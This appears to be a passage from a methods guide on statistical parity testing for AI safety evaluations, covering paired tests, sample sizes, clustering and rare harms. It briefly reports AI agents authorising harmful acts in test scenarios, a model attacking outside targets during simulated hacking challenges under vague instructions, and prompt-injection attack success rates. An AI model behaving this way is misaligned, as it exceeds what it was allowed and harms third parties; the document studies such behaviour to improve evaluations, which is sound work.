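The observed ratio is 46/40 = 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.51. B does not meet a ratio margin of 1.3, because the upper limit of the interval is well above it.

It also narrowly fails the test with a ratio margin of 1.5, even though that margin equals 2 pp if A's rate is exactly 4%. The results differ because A's true rate is uncertain. If that rate is 3.5%, a ratio of 1.5 allows an increase of only 1.75 pp, while the absolute margin still allows 2 pp.

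An evaluator who had planned a paired test with a 2 pp margin could report that, on tasks like these and with one attempt per task, B's violation rate is less than 2 pp above A's. The evaluator should add that the observed rate was higher for B, that the data do not show that the difference is below 1 pp, and that they are compatible with B committing up to about 50% more violations than A. Writing "B is as safe as A" or "B is not worse than A" without the margin would hide this information, since the test only ruled out that B is worse by 2 pp or more.

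A developer who switched to the paired test after seeing the unpaired test fail would have chosen the right analysis for a bad reason. The pass would still be valid here, because the design was paired from the start and the unpaired formula was wrong for it. But a reader can't easily tell that switch from a search through several methods for one that passes, so the European Medicines Agency wants the method for calculating the interval fixed in advance.

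### Low rates and small samples

The intervals so far are Wald intervals, the simplest kind. They use a standard error estimated from the observed rates and rely on the assumption that chance errors follow a normal curve. This method works reasonably well with 36 discordant tasks but is unreliable when violations are rare or the evaluation is small.

The failure is most obvious when violation rates are 0% or 100%. If neither agent violates on any task, the discordance and the standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. Taken literally, this interval would mean that the agents are equivalent within any margin, even after only ten tasks.

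Score intervals avoid this. For each possible true difference, a score method calculates the standard error that would apply if that difference were the true one, and keeps the differences that the data do not contradict. Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, developed a version for paired data. When no task separates the agents, its 95% limits are ±3.84/(*n* + 3.84), where *n* is the number of tasks:

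| Tasks, with no discordant outcomes | Wald interval | Tango's score interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 to 0 | ±27.8 pp |
| 100 | 0 to 0 | ±3.7 pp |
| 200 | 0 to 0 | ±1.9 pp |
| 1,000 | 0 to 0 | ±0.4 pp |

The Wald interval is still too narrow when there is only one violation. Suppose A has no violations on 100 tasks and B has one. The Wald interval for the difference ends at 2.95 pp, so B passes with a margin of 3 pp. Tango's interval ends at 5.4 pp, so B fails. The Wald standard error is too small because it is calculated as if B's true rate were close to the observed 1%, although a true rate of 4% or 5% could also produce one violation in 100 tasks.

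To test a difference θ, Tango's method uses the statistic

(*b* − *c* − *n*θ) / √(*n*(2*q* + θ(1 − θ))),

where *b* and *c* are the numbers of tasks on which only B and only A violate, and *q* is the best estimate of how often only A would violate if θ were the true difference. In the running example, with θ = 2 pp, *q* is about 1.1% and the statistic is −2.16, compared with −2.33 from the simple method. The p-value rises from 0.010 to 0.015 and the upper end of the interval from 1.8 to 1.9 pp, so B still passes. With θ = 0, the statistic is the square root of McNemar's.

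Farrington and Manning's score test suits independent samples, such as results from two models tested on different tasks. Newcombe's method calculates a Wilson score interval for each model, then combines the two into an interval for the difference. PSI AIMS's *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS* describes a version for paired data that corrects for the correlation between the paired results. In the running example, this version gives the same limits as Tango's method after rounding.

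Exact methods calculate probabilities directly instead of approximating them. They guarantee that the error rate stays below its stated level, but the actual rate is often far below it, so they need more data to reach a conclusion. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that a compromise called the mid-p test performed well, and preferred it to the exact version of McNemar's test. For the running example, the two-sided p-value is 0.41 from the exact test and 0.32 from the mid-p test. Both versions test the null hypothesis of equality, as does Fisher's exact test for independent samples, so an evaluator who wants an exact test of parity needs one designed for a non-zero margin.

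Bowyer and colleagues simulated many evaluations with known true accuracies and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions and a single model, simple 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples gave worse results. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed data, also fell short of their stated rate, while Wilson intervals came close to it. The simulations drew true accuracies evenly from 0% to 100%, so most were far from the low violation rates that matter for safety, where simple intervals perform worst.

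### A safety study of speculative decoding

In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) used TOST to test whether a method of speeding up a model changed its safety. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few pieces of text and the larger target model checks them. An unsafe draft model might therefore influence the target's output. At temperature zero, however, the target always picks its most likely next piece of text, so in theory the draft should make no difference apart from rounding errors.

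Kadadekar compared the target models' outputs with and without speculative decoding on four safety and two capability benchmarks. With a margin of ±3 percentage points, 25 of 27 comparisons passed. The two failures were on the capability benchmarks, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, where the model scored 100% under both conditions. The observed difference was zero, but the Wald standard error was also zero, so the test could not produce a valid result.

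Kadadekar treats the two failures as edge cases and does not count them against the method. That is reasonable, but a score interval would have made the exception unnecessary. Tango's 95% limits would be about ±1.3 pp for the study's 285 MMLU questions and ±1.9 pp for its 200 ARC questions, so both comparisons would pass. The perfect scores are also worth checking because they may point to a fault in the grading. The target models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the median MMLU accuracy among the models in Singh's collection was 49%.

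Some of the passes are harder to explain than the failures. In one, the model refused 79% of harmful requests under both conditions, with 100 prompts in each. Kadadekar's published script uses only the totals for each condition, so the test is unpaired. The standard error is then about 5.8 pp and the 90% interval is about ±9.5 pp, so an ordinary TOST could not pass at ±3 pp. In another, which changed the number format used in the calculations, the rate on a jailbreak benchmark rose by 2.7 pp. Passing at ±3 pp would require a standard error below about 0.18 pp. Even with the most favourable pairing, that would take nearly 8,000 samples, but the study had 4,006 for that pair of models across all benchmarks.

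The paired results are much better evidence. With the looser of two rules for accepting the draft's proposals, the score changed on only two to four of 953 prompts for each pair of models. Even if all four changes were for the worse and fell among the 468 safety prompts, the upper end of Tango's 95% interval would be about 2.2 percentage points, below the margin.

Kadadekar also trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers. On its own, it refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the normal draft. When it served as the draft, the final output was identical to the output with the normal draft on all 4,006 samples. No statistical test is needed for those prompts, since identical text is equally safe. Repeating the runs with two different random seeds also produced identical output, so the study counts the same evidence more than once when it pools the repeats to narrow its uncertainty.

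### Bayesian alternatives

A p-value of 0.010 does not mean that B has a 1% chance of being worse than A by 2 pp or more. Calculating that chance requires a Bayesian analysis, which uses the data to update a prior (a distribution of how likely each possible difference is before the test) into a posterior.

Suppose the evaluator starts with a flat prior over the four possible outcomes of a task: both agents violate, only A does, only B does, or neither does. After the 1,000 tasks in the running example, the posterior probability is about 99% that B is less than 2 pp worse than A, about 74% that it is less than 1 pp worse, and about 83% that it is worse at all. An operator can use these figures directly, for example by weighing the 26% chance that B is more than 1 pp worse against the damage the extra incidents would cause.

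Bayesian intervals also give sensible results when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend them for small evaluations. In their simulations of paired comparisons, these intervals contained the true difference about as often as they should, while the alternatives did badly with little data. The extra computation is negligible compared with running the models.

The main objection is that someone has to choose the prior. Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors so that the data determine the result, and they found that their intervals generally did no worse than simple ones even when the flat prior was a poor match for the truth. But a developer might argue that B is only a small update to A and so justifies a more informative prior. That could mean assuming most of what the test is supposed to show. For example, if the prior for the difference is a normal curve centred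 on zero with a standard deviation of 1 pp, the probability that B is within the 2 pp margin is 98% before anyone runs a task.

Requiring a posterior probability above 95% also doesn't guarantee a 5% limit on false passes, the way a TOST at the 5% level does. A regulator judging many developers' claims may care more about that limit than about the probability for any one model. An evaluator can combine the two approaches by fixing a sceptical prior in advance and then simulating how often a candidate exactly at the margin would pass.

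Another option is the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Unlike a difference test, it can favour the hypothesis of no difference. That makes it attractive for parity claims, but it depends heavily on which differences the alternative hypothesis makes likely. In the running example, the data favour exactly equal rates by about 27 to 1 if the alternative is the flat prior, which spreads probability over differences as large as 50 pp or more. If the alternative is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 pp, the same data favour equality by only about 2 to 1.

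A Bayes factor for exact equality also tests the wrong claim, since the evaluator doesn't need to show that the two agents have identical violation rates. The evaluator can compare "worse by less than 2 pp" with "worse by 2 pp or more". With the flat prior, the Bayes factor is about 65 to 1 in favour of the first. This comparison is closer to the safety claim, but it still depends on the prior, so a posterior probability with a stated prior is usually easier to interpret.

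### Stopping early

Agent tasks can be expensive, so an evaluator may want to check the results during the run and stop once the answer is clear. Doing this with the ordinary test makes false passes more likely. If the evaluator tests after every 200 tasks up to 1,000 and stops at the first pass, a candidate exactly at the margin has about a 7% chance of passing instead of 2.5%.

Stopping the test because B looks bad can't produce a false pass if the evaluator then reports that B did not pass.

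One way to correct for repeated looks at the data is to plan them in advance and use a stricter significance threshold at every look. With five equally spaced looks, a threshold of about 0.8% at each one keeps the overall error rate at 2.5%.

E-values, the measure of evidence that Koobs and Koning use to compare many margins, allow the evaluator to check after every task. The evaluator starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each task by

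1 + λ(*M* − *D*),

where *D* is 1 if only B violates, −1 if only A does and 0 otherwise, and λ is a small number fixed in advance. With *M* = 0.02 and λ = 0.3, a task on which only B violates multiplies the score by 0.706, a task on which only A does multiplies it by 1.306, and any other task multiplies it by 1.006. If B is truly worse by 2 pp or more, each factor is at most 1 on average. The chance that the score ever reaches 40 is then at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%, however often the evaluator looks.

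This freedom can require more tasks. After the 1,000 tasks in the running example, the score is only about 12, although B has already passed the ordinary paired test. If violations continued at the same rates, the score would reach 40 after about 1,500 tasks. The method saves money when B is clearly safer than the margin requires, and costs more when the result is close.

Early stopping also leaves fewer tasks on which to find rare kinds of harm, and an evaluation that stops after a lucky run will tend to make B look safer than it is. The tasks have to come in random order, since otherwise a developer could put the least tempting ones first and B could pass before reaching the more tempting ones.

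Changing the planned number of tasks partway through is also risky. The European Medicines Agency warns that changing the sample size during a non-inferiority or equivalence trial can substantially raise the error rate, even when the people making the change don't know which results belong to which treatment. An evaluator who can't say in advance how many tasks the test will need is better off using a method designed for continuous checking than extending an ordinary test until the model passes.

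## How many tasks and runs are needed

With 1,000 tasks, agent B passed the paired non-inferiority test at a margin of 2 percentage points and failed it at 1 point. An evaluator who prefers the stricter margin can calculate how many tasks the test needs, and so find out before paying for the runs if a claim would take too many tasks to support.

### The sample-size formula

B passes if the observed difference plus 1.96 standard errors is below the margin *M*. Suppose the evaluator wants 80% power for a candidate whose true difference from A is *d*. Chance puts the observed difference more than 0.84 standard errors above *d* only 20% of the time, so B has an 80% chance of passing if

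*d* + 0.84 standard errors + 1.96 standard errors = *M*.

The standard error therefore has to be (*M* − *d*)/2.80. For paired data, its square is (discordance − *d*²) divided by the number of tasks, which gives

number of tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (discordance − *d*²) / (*M* − *d*)².

The discordance in the running example is 3.6%. If A and B are equally safe, *d* is zero, and a margin of 1 pp requires 7.85 × 0.036 / 0.01² ≈ 2,826 tasks. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 6,000 tasks for each agent.

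An equivalence test needs more tasks than a non-inferiority test because it can fail if chance pushes the measured difference too far in either direction. When *d* is zero, the 20% chance of failure is split evenly, with 10% for each direction. The constant for a 10% chance is 1.28 instead of 0.84, which raises the multiplier from 7.85 to 10.51 and the number of tasks to about 3,783.

| Margin | Non-inferiority, agents equally safe | Equivalence, agents equally safe | Non-inferiority, B truly 0.6 pp worse |
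|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pp | 707 | 946 | 1,440 |
| 1 pp | 2,826 | 3,783 | 17,600 |
| 0.5 pp | 11,300 | 15,100 | B should fail |
| 0.2 pp | 70,600 | 94,600 | B should fail |

If the agents are equally safe, halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks needed. The operator who could repair only 100 extra incidents a month needed a margin of 0.2 percentage points, which requires about 70,600 tasks. Running that many may be feasible for short prompts but rarely for agent tasks that take hours.

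The last column shows that the number of tasks needed depends heavily on the true difference. Schumi and Wittes note that planners of non-inferiority trials usually assume that the two treatments work equally well. If B is 0.6 pp worse than A, it is only 0.4 pp inside a 1 pp margin, and the test needs about 17,600 tasks. An evaluator who had assumed no difference and planned for 2,826 tasks would have a 20% chance of passing B, even though B is within the margin.

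A developer who expects B to be safer than A can plan a smaller test. If B's true rate is 0.5 pp lower than A's, about 1,260 tasks are enough at a margin of 1 pp. But if the two agents are equally safe, a test of that size has only 46% power. As in the drug trials, an overly optimistic guess makes B more likely to fail the test but doesn't raise the 2.5% limit on false passes. A regulator therefore needs to check only the margin and the analysis, not the developer's guess about *d*.

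### Estimating the discordance

The evaluator can choose the margin and the error rates but has to estimate the discordance, which can't exceed the sum of the two agents' violation rates. Two agents that each violate on 4% of tasks can get different outcomes on at most 8% of them, which happens if they never violate on the same task. Planning for 8% is safe, but it raises the number of tasks needed at a 1 pp margin from 2,826 to about 6,280.

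A pilot gives a better estimate of the discordance, though a small pilot is imprecise. If the agents get different outcomes on 7 of 200 pilot tasks, the 95% interval for the discordance runs from about 1.7% to 7.0%. The main test might then need anywhere from 1,300 to 5,500 tasks. Planning for the upper part of that range makes it less tempting to extend the test later.

Published results can help too. Singh collected item-by-item scores for 1,707 comparisons between a compressed language model and its original. The median discordance was 12.0%, while the median net difference in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points. The net difference is smaller because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In 145 comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, compression turned 17% of the answers from right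 to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right.

The test size needed to confirm equivalence depends on the discordance, which can't be determined from the two models' scores, so a small test may not be enough even when the scores are nearly identical. Most of Singh's comparisons were too small, with 1,207 of them (71%) showing neither equivalence within 2 pp nor a significant difference.

With newer compression methods, 78% of comparisons were still unresolved. The median discordance in this group, which consisted of more recent versions of Llama 3.1 from a single vendor, was 4.8%, compared with 13.7% for community-made versions of models from 2023.

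These percentages partly reflect how Singh divided the data. MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, supplied 1,311 of the comparisons, and Singh counted each of its subjects separately. A developer who tested a model on all of MMLU would have a much better chance of a clear result. With 200 questions and 12% discordance, chance typically produces a gap of about 1.7 percentage points, so some of the median net difference is probably noise.

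Singh's discordance figures also come from accuracy tests of compressed models. A new generation of a model may differ from its predecessor on many more items than a compressed copy differs from its original. On a safety benchmark, however, low violation rates can keep discordance well below 12%. If the benchmark isn't in the collection, Singh advises evaluators to measure discordance on their own pair of models.

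### A correction to the published tables

Singh uses the discordance figures to tabulate how many items an equivalence claim needs, with a stated power of 80%. These numbers are too low, because they give a power of only 60%. The formula assumes that the true difference is zero but uses 0.84, the constant for 80% power in a single one-sided test. Equivalence requires two such tests to succeed, and each has a 20% chance of failing. One fails when the estimated difference is too high and the other when it is too low, so they don't fail together, and the chance that both succeed is 100% − 20% − 20% = 60%.

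Lakens (2017), a primer also titled *Equivalence Tests*, gives the formula with 1.28 for this case. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* uses 1.28 when the true difference is zero and 0.84 otherwise. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, a guide to trials that randomise whole groups such as clinics, also makes the mistake of using 0.84 in its equivalence formulas.

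The table shows the effect at a margin of 2 pp. GPQA consists of very difficult science questions and GSM8K of school mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Median discordance | Items in Singh's table | Items for 80% power | Items for 80% power, 2.5% error on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 | 1,270 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 | 2,010 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 | 3,680 |
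| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 | 3,150 |

The correction adds about 39% to every figure. Singh allows a 5% error on each side, and using the stricter 2.5% would raise the figures further. The mistake does not affect the finding that most comparisons were unresolved, because that finding came from running the tests on the data, not from the planning formula. Singh's observation that harder benchmarks do not necessarily need more items also still holds. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many items, because compression changed fewer of its outcomes.

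Some benchmarks have too few questions to test equivalence within any useful margin. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* compared three pairs of evaluation settings on GPQA Diamond, using a margin of 0.015 on the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth. With only 198 questions, all three comparisons were inconclusive. Rearranging the sample-size formula gives the smallest margin a benchmark can support. For right-or-wrong scores with a discordance of 4.8%, an equivalence test on 198 questions needs a margin of at least about 5 pp to reach 80% power.

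### When many runs share a scenario

The formula treats every task as a separate draw from the tasks the agents might meet. Writing a realistic agent scenario can take days, so evaluators often run a few scenarios many times, and runs of the same scenario tend to give similar results.

Suppose the 1,000 tasks in the running example are 100 scenarios, each run ten times with both agents. Each pair of runs scores 1 if only B violates, −1 if only A does, and 0 otherwise. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar these scores are within a scenario. Another run of the same scenario is as informative as a new scenario if ρ is 0, and adds no information if ρ is 1.

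With *m* runs per scenario, the variance of the average difference grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 1,000 runs per agent give only about as much precision as 357 runs on separate tasks. The standard error rises from 0.60 to 0.60 × √2.8 ≈ 1.00 pp. The 95% interval, which was −0.6 to +1.8 pp, widens to −1.4 to +2.6 pp, so B no longer passes at a margin of 2 pp.

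With the same 1,000 runs per agent and the same observed difference, the upper end of the interval depends on how the evaluator divides the runs:

| Scenarios × runs of each | Design effect | Upper end of 95% interval | 2 pp margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 pp | met |
| 500 × 2 | 1.2 | 1.9 pp | met |
| 200 × 5 | 1.8 | 2.2 pp | missed |
| 100 × 10 | 2.8 | 2.6 pp | missed |

Running the same 100 scenarios more often would not be enough to support the claim. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would stay at about 0.85 pp, because a different 100 scenarios might have given a different average. The upper end of the interval would still be about 2.3 pp.

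### Ten prompts and thousands of runs

A safety evaluation with only ten prompts shows how large the effect can be. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) fine-tuned models on different written constitutions and measured how often each one, acting as an agent, authorised something harmful, running each prompt 240 or 270 times per model. A model trained on a virtue-ethics constitution authorised the harmful act in 8.5% of its 2,460 runs, and a model trained on a minimal version did so in 8.7%.

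Del Pinal and colleagues point out that ten prompts do not give 2,460 independent observations. They calculated one difference per prompt and tested those ten numbers, which gave a p-value of 0.91. The corresponding 95% interval for the difference is about 0.2 ± 3.2 pp, so the two models would fail an equivalence test with a 2 pp margin. If all the runs were independent, the interval would be 0.2 ± 1.6 pp and the models would pass.

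An evaluator can't ignore clustering just because the correlation between runs of the same prompt looks negligible. Here it is only about 0.01, but with roughly 246 runs per prompt, the design effect is about 3. An interval based on only ten prompts also needs a multiplier larger than 1.96.

The close match between the two averages also depended on one prompt. On a scenario about a drug launch, the first model authorised the harmful act in 48% of runs and the second in 37%. On the other nine prompts, the second model's rate was higher by an average of 1.4 percentage points. Replacing the drug launch prompt with a different one could easily have changed which model looked safer.

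For a claim about one particular prompt, the runs do count as separate observations, and Del Pinal and colleagues analyse each prompt that way. The right analysis depends on the estimand, but few developers would want a safety claim that covers only ten prompts.

In the extreme case, repeated runs are exact copies. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), an evaluation of agent security, started with 10,200 recorded executions across four models, but only 15 distinct tasks remained after the researchers removed duplicates. Executions with the same complete input always produced the same output, so repeating them added no information about how the models would behave on other tasks.

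Evaluators can report results from related tasks honestly without discarding any of them. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested the safety of 12 models as workplace agents, running each model three times on each of 375 task instances, for 13,500 runs in total. Many instances were variants of one another, so the researchers grouped them into 71 clusters and calculated intervals by resampling whole clusters.

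### Predicting the cost of clustering

An evaluator planning a test needs an estimate of ρ, which varies a lot between benchmarks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on two benchmarks. One was GSM-Symbolic, which creates many versions of each mathematics problem by changing details in a template. Problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. The standard deviation of a score on 100 problems was 2.7 pp when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 pp when the problems were ten versions each of ten templates.

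On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with tasks from 12 software repositories, the correlation between tasks from the same repository was only about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of from the whole benchmark still increased the standard deviation by about 25%, so the 40 tasks gave only as much precision as about 26 drawn from the whole benchmark. Qiu could predict this increase from the public results of ten earlier coding systems, and three were nearly enough. A developer with results for older models may therefore be able to plan a new test without paying for a pilot.

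Qiu studied the scores of single models. For a parity test, the relevant correlation is between differences in two models' scores. This correlation will often be lower because pairing removes difficulty that both models share. If possible, the evaluator should calculate it from earlier comparisons of two models.

Earlier data also help the analysis when there are few clusters. The usual method resamples whole clusters, but with so few there is little to resample. On SWE-bench, Qiu found that 95% intervals from this method contained the true score only 53% of the time with two repositories, and never with one. Widening ordinary intervals using a correlation estimated from other data raised the figure to about 94%.

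The same correction worked badly for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. On the most concentrated test, the intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time. A safety claim about an attacker who can try repeatedly uses the same kind of measure, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a correction for single attempts will also work for repeated ones.

### More scenarios or more runs

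New scenarios are more informative than repeated runs, but they cost more. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates the variance of an agent's results into differences between tasks and inconsistency within a task. Repetition reduces only the second. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimated that, on a set of coding problems, repetition could narrow the intervals by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. It recommends starting with a pilot of two or three runs per problem to see how much repetition would help.

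If the evaluator knows the costs, the cheapest number of runs per scenario is

√((cost of a new scenario / cost of one run with both agents) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

Suppose writing a new scenario costs 25 times as much as running both agents on it once, and ρ is 0.2. The cheapest design then has √(25 × 4) = 10 runs per scenario. For a margin of 1 pp, multiplying the 2,826 tasks by the design effect of 2.8 gives about 7,900 runs per agent over 790 scenarios. This costs about 60% less than writing 2,826 scenarios and running each one once. If writing a scenario cost the same as running both agents on it once, two runs per scenario would be cheapest.

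### What zero violations can rule out

The number of tasks becomes a serious obstacle when the harm is rare. Suppose agent B completes 1,000 independent runs without a violation. If its true violation rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1,000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the data rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. The general version is the rule of three:

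upper limit on the rate ≈ 3 / number of runs.

A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 violations in a million opportunities. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a violation, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000. Clustering raises these limits too. If the 1,000 runs are ten repetitions of 100 scenarios and the agent always behaves the same way within a scenario, the limit is 3/100, or 3%.

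The rule applies to one agent's rate and is a poor basis for comparing two agents. If A and B both complete 1,000 runs with no violations, the data are compatible with a rate of 0.001% for A and 0.3% for B, which is 300 times as high.

A direct comparison of rare harms needs far more runs. Suppose A's violation rate is 0.1% and the evaluator wants to exclude a 50% increase, a margin of 0.05 pp. If the two agents are equally safe and the evaluator treats their results as independent, 80% power requires

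7.85 × 2 × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0005² ≈ 62,700 runs for each agent.

This calculation fixes the margin at 0.05 percentage points. If the evaluator instead tests whether the ratio of the two rates is below 1.5, uncertainty about A's rate also matters, and the event formula from the diabetes trials gives about 95,500 runs per agent.

Pairing helps only if the agents tend to commit violations on the same tasks. If they share half of their violations, the discordance is 0.1%, and a paired test with a margin of 0.05 pp still needs about 31,400 tasks, 31 times as many as in the running example.

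### Alternatives to counting rare violations

The largest reduction in runs comes from using harder tasks, the counterpart of high-risk patients in the diabetes trials. When the violation rate is 4%, ruling out a 50% increase in an unpaired test takes about 1,500 runs per agent instead of 62,700. The result applies to ordinary tasks only if the ratio between the two agents' violation rates is the same there.

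Evaluators can check part of this assumption by grouping tasks by how strongly they tempt the agents. Suppose B's violation rate is equal to A's on tasks where A violates 20% of the time, 1.3 times as high where A violates 4% of the time, and 1.7 times as high where A violates 1% of the time. The ratio rises as the tasks become more ordinary, so the result on the most tempting tasks would be misleading.

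Another option is to measure a more common behaviour that usually comes before the harm, such as an agent looking up how to disable a security check. This proxy works only if it leads to harm equally often in both agents. If both look up the instructions on 2% of tasks, but A then disables the check in 5% of those cases and B in 10%, their proxy rates are equal even though their true violation rates are 0.1% and 0.2%.

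Two models can score the same on a proxy test and still behave differently as agents. Del Pinal and colleagues compared a model trained on the virtue-based constitution with one trained to be subordinate to humans. Each complied with 3.6% of 56 written requests in the chemical and biological category of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. But in an agent scenario labelled "precursor shipment", the first model authorised the harmful act in 71% of 240 runs and the second in 96%. Fifty-six requests are too few to establish parity even on the written test, but the large gap in the agent scenario suggests that the written test is a poor substitute.

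An evaluator with access to a model's internals may be able to estimate small probabilities of violations without waiting for them to occur naturally. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this for a given input by combining model steering, which makes harmful outputs more common, with statistical methods for rare events. Importance sampling is a classic method of this kind. If a steered model produces a harmful answer 10% of the time, and each such answer is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, the original model's rate is about 0.01%.

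Importance sampling will usually underestimate the risk if the original model produces some harmful outputs that the steered version almost never does. Long agent runs are especially difficult because the evaluator has to multiply the probability ratios over every step, and a few runs can dominate the result. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks* covers one input at a time, and a small change to the input can change the estimated risk, so evaluators still need a representative set of tasks.

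Extrapolation deals with the range of inputs more directly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated each query's elicitation probability, the probability that it produces a certain harmful behaviour. This is more informative than recording whether a single response was harmful, because a query with a 1% chance of producing a harmful response will look safe 99% of the time. They found that the largest elicitation probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. Extending this trend let them forecast behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

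Such a forecast assumes that the trend continues and that later queries resemble the tested ones. An attacker who discovers a new technique can violate both assumptions. To claim parity, the evaluator also needs a forecast for each agent that is accurate enough for the margin. If either forecast could be wrong by a factor of two, comparing them cannot rule out a 50% increase.

An evaluator who can't defend any of these assumptions can only report an upper limit for B alone. If B commits no violations in 30,000 independent runs, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that B's violation rate on such tasks is below about 0.01%. This limit doesn't show that B is as safe as A, and whether it is low enough depends on the harm.

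## Checking that the evaluation could have found a difference

Running more tasks helps only if the evaluation can distinguish a safer agent from a more dangerous one. If the tasks are too easy, or the grader misses most violations, extra tasks only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. Assay sensitivity is the ability of a trial or evaluation to show a real difference.

Poor assay sensitivity does more harm in a parity test than in a difference test. A careless evaluation tends to make A and B look alike, which helps a developer claiming parity but usually hurts one trying to show that B is safer than A. The European Medicines Agency draft calls this a crucial difference from superiority trials. It warns that even unsystematic flaws in a trial can make a false finding of non-inferiority more likely, and that the size of the resulting bias is generally unknown. If assay sensitivity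 is in doubt, the comparison may be impossible to interpret.

### What a placebo group adds

The agency considers a three-arm trial the best scientific design for comparing a new drug with an established one. The investigators randomly assign patients to the new drug, the established drug or a placebo. Before comparing the two drugs, they check that the established drug beats the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials. If it does, the trial can detect an effect of that size, so a small difference between the two drugs is informative.

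The *Hypericum* Depression Trial tested St John's wort against both a standard antidepressant and a placebo. *Defined Natural Products as Adjunctive Therapies* reports that neither treatment clearly did better than the placebo. The cause may have been the choice of patients, poor assay sensitivity or a real lack of effect. Without the placebo group, similar results for the herb and the drug could have looked like evidence that the herb works as well as the drug.

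Investigators who can't include a placebo group have to compare their trial with earlier ones on points such as how patients responded to the established drug, how often people departed from the protocol and how much data was missing. If assay sensitivity is doubtful from the start, the agency advises against a non-inferiority trial without a placebo group. If a placebo group isn't feasible in that case, the only option may be to show that the new drug is better than the established one.

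An AI evaluator can easily use the comparison with earlier trials too. If nobody has changed agent A, but it took the harmful shortcut on 4% of tasks last year and takes it on 1% of the same tasks now, something in the evaluation has probably broken.

### Tasks on which almost every model passes

If B's true violation rate on a benchmark is 1%, B is no more than 2 percentage points worse than any reference, even one that never commits a violation. The choice of tasks has therefore determined the result before anyone compares the agents.

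Many safety benchmarks are close to this ceiling. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HELM Safety, a widely used suite of safety benchmarks. Four of its datasets might plausibly measure whether models refuse harmful requests. On three, the mean pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. Only HarmBench, with a mean pass rate of 67%, had enough variation to analyse item by item. The other three may still separate weaker models, but they are of little use for comparing two strong ones.

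Equivalence tests are easy to pass when all the models score near the maximum. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports equivalence within 5 percentage points for all 28 pairs of models in its top group, which it calls the ceiling models. Their scores may well be equivalent, but these models were very unlikely to fail the test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company dropped two evaluations of prompt injection, in which text from an outside source tries to take control of the agent, because recent models had saturated them. Astra scores 99.99% on a related test of whether the model keeps to its higher-priority instructions, so a future model could match that score and still be much weaker against a new kind of attack. A harder test leaves more room for differences. On 1,810 curated attacks from the security company Gray Swan, with 15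 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

If the tasks are a fair sample of real use, two agents that almost never commit violations on them are both safe on that kind of work. But their near-perfect scores don't justify extending that claim to harder situations that the benchmark doesn't contain.

A more detailed outcome can also restore some sensitivity. The European Medicines Agency wants equivalence trials to use an outcome that will show any difference between treatments, and it generally regards quantities as more sensitive than yes-or-no results. An evaluator could score the severity of each violation instead of only counting them, though the margin would then have to be set on the severity scale.

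### Weak elicitation and invalid runs

An evaluation can also miss a difference because its test conditions rarely elicit the unsafe behavior. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Astra on simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether using the internet was allowed, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. An evaluator who used only the explicit instructions would measure a rate of 0.4% and could conclude that Astra is as safe as a model that behaves very differently from it under vague instructions. Either set of instructions may suit a particular claim, but users often give vague ones.

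The tester's skill also affects whether an evaluation finds a difference. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a tool in which one model plays the user and tries to draw out a chosen behaviour from another. They tried it on models they had instructed to behave oddly. For one odd behaviour, the altered and unaltered models differed by about 6 points on a 10-point scale when Claude Opus 4.1 was the tester, but by about 1 point when GPT-5 tested the same models.

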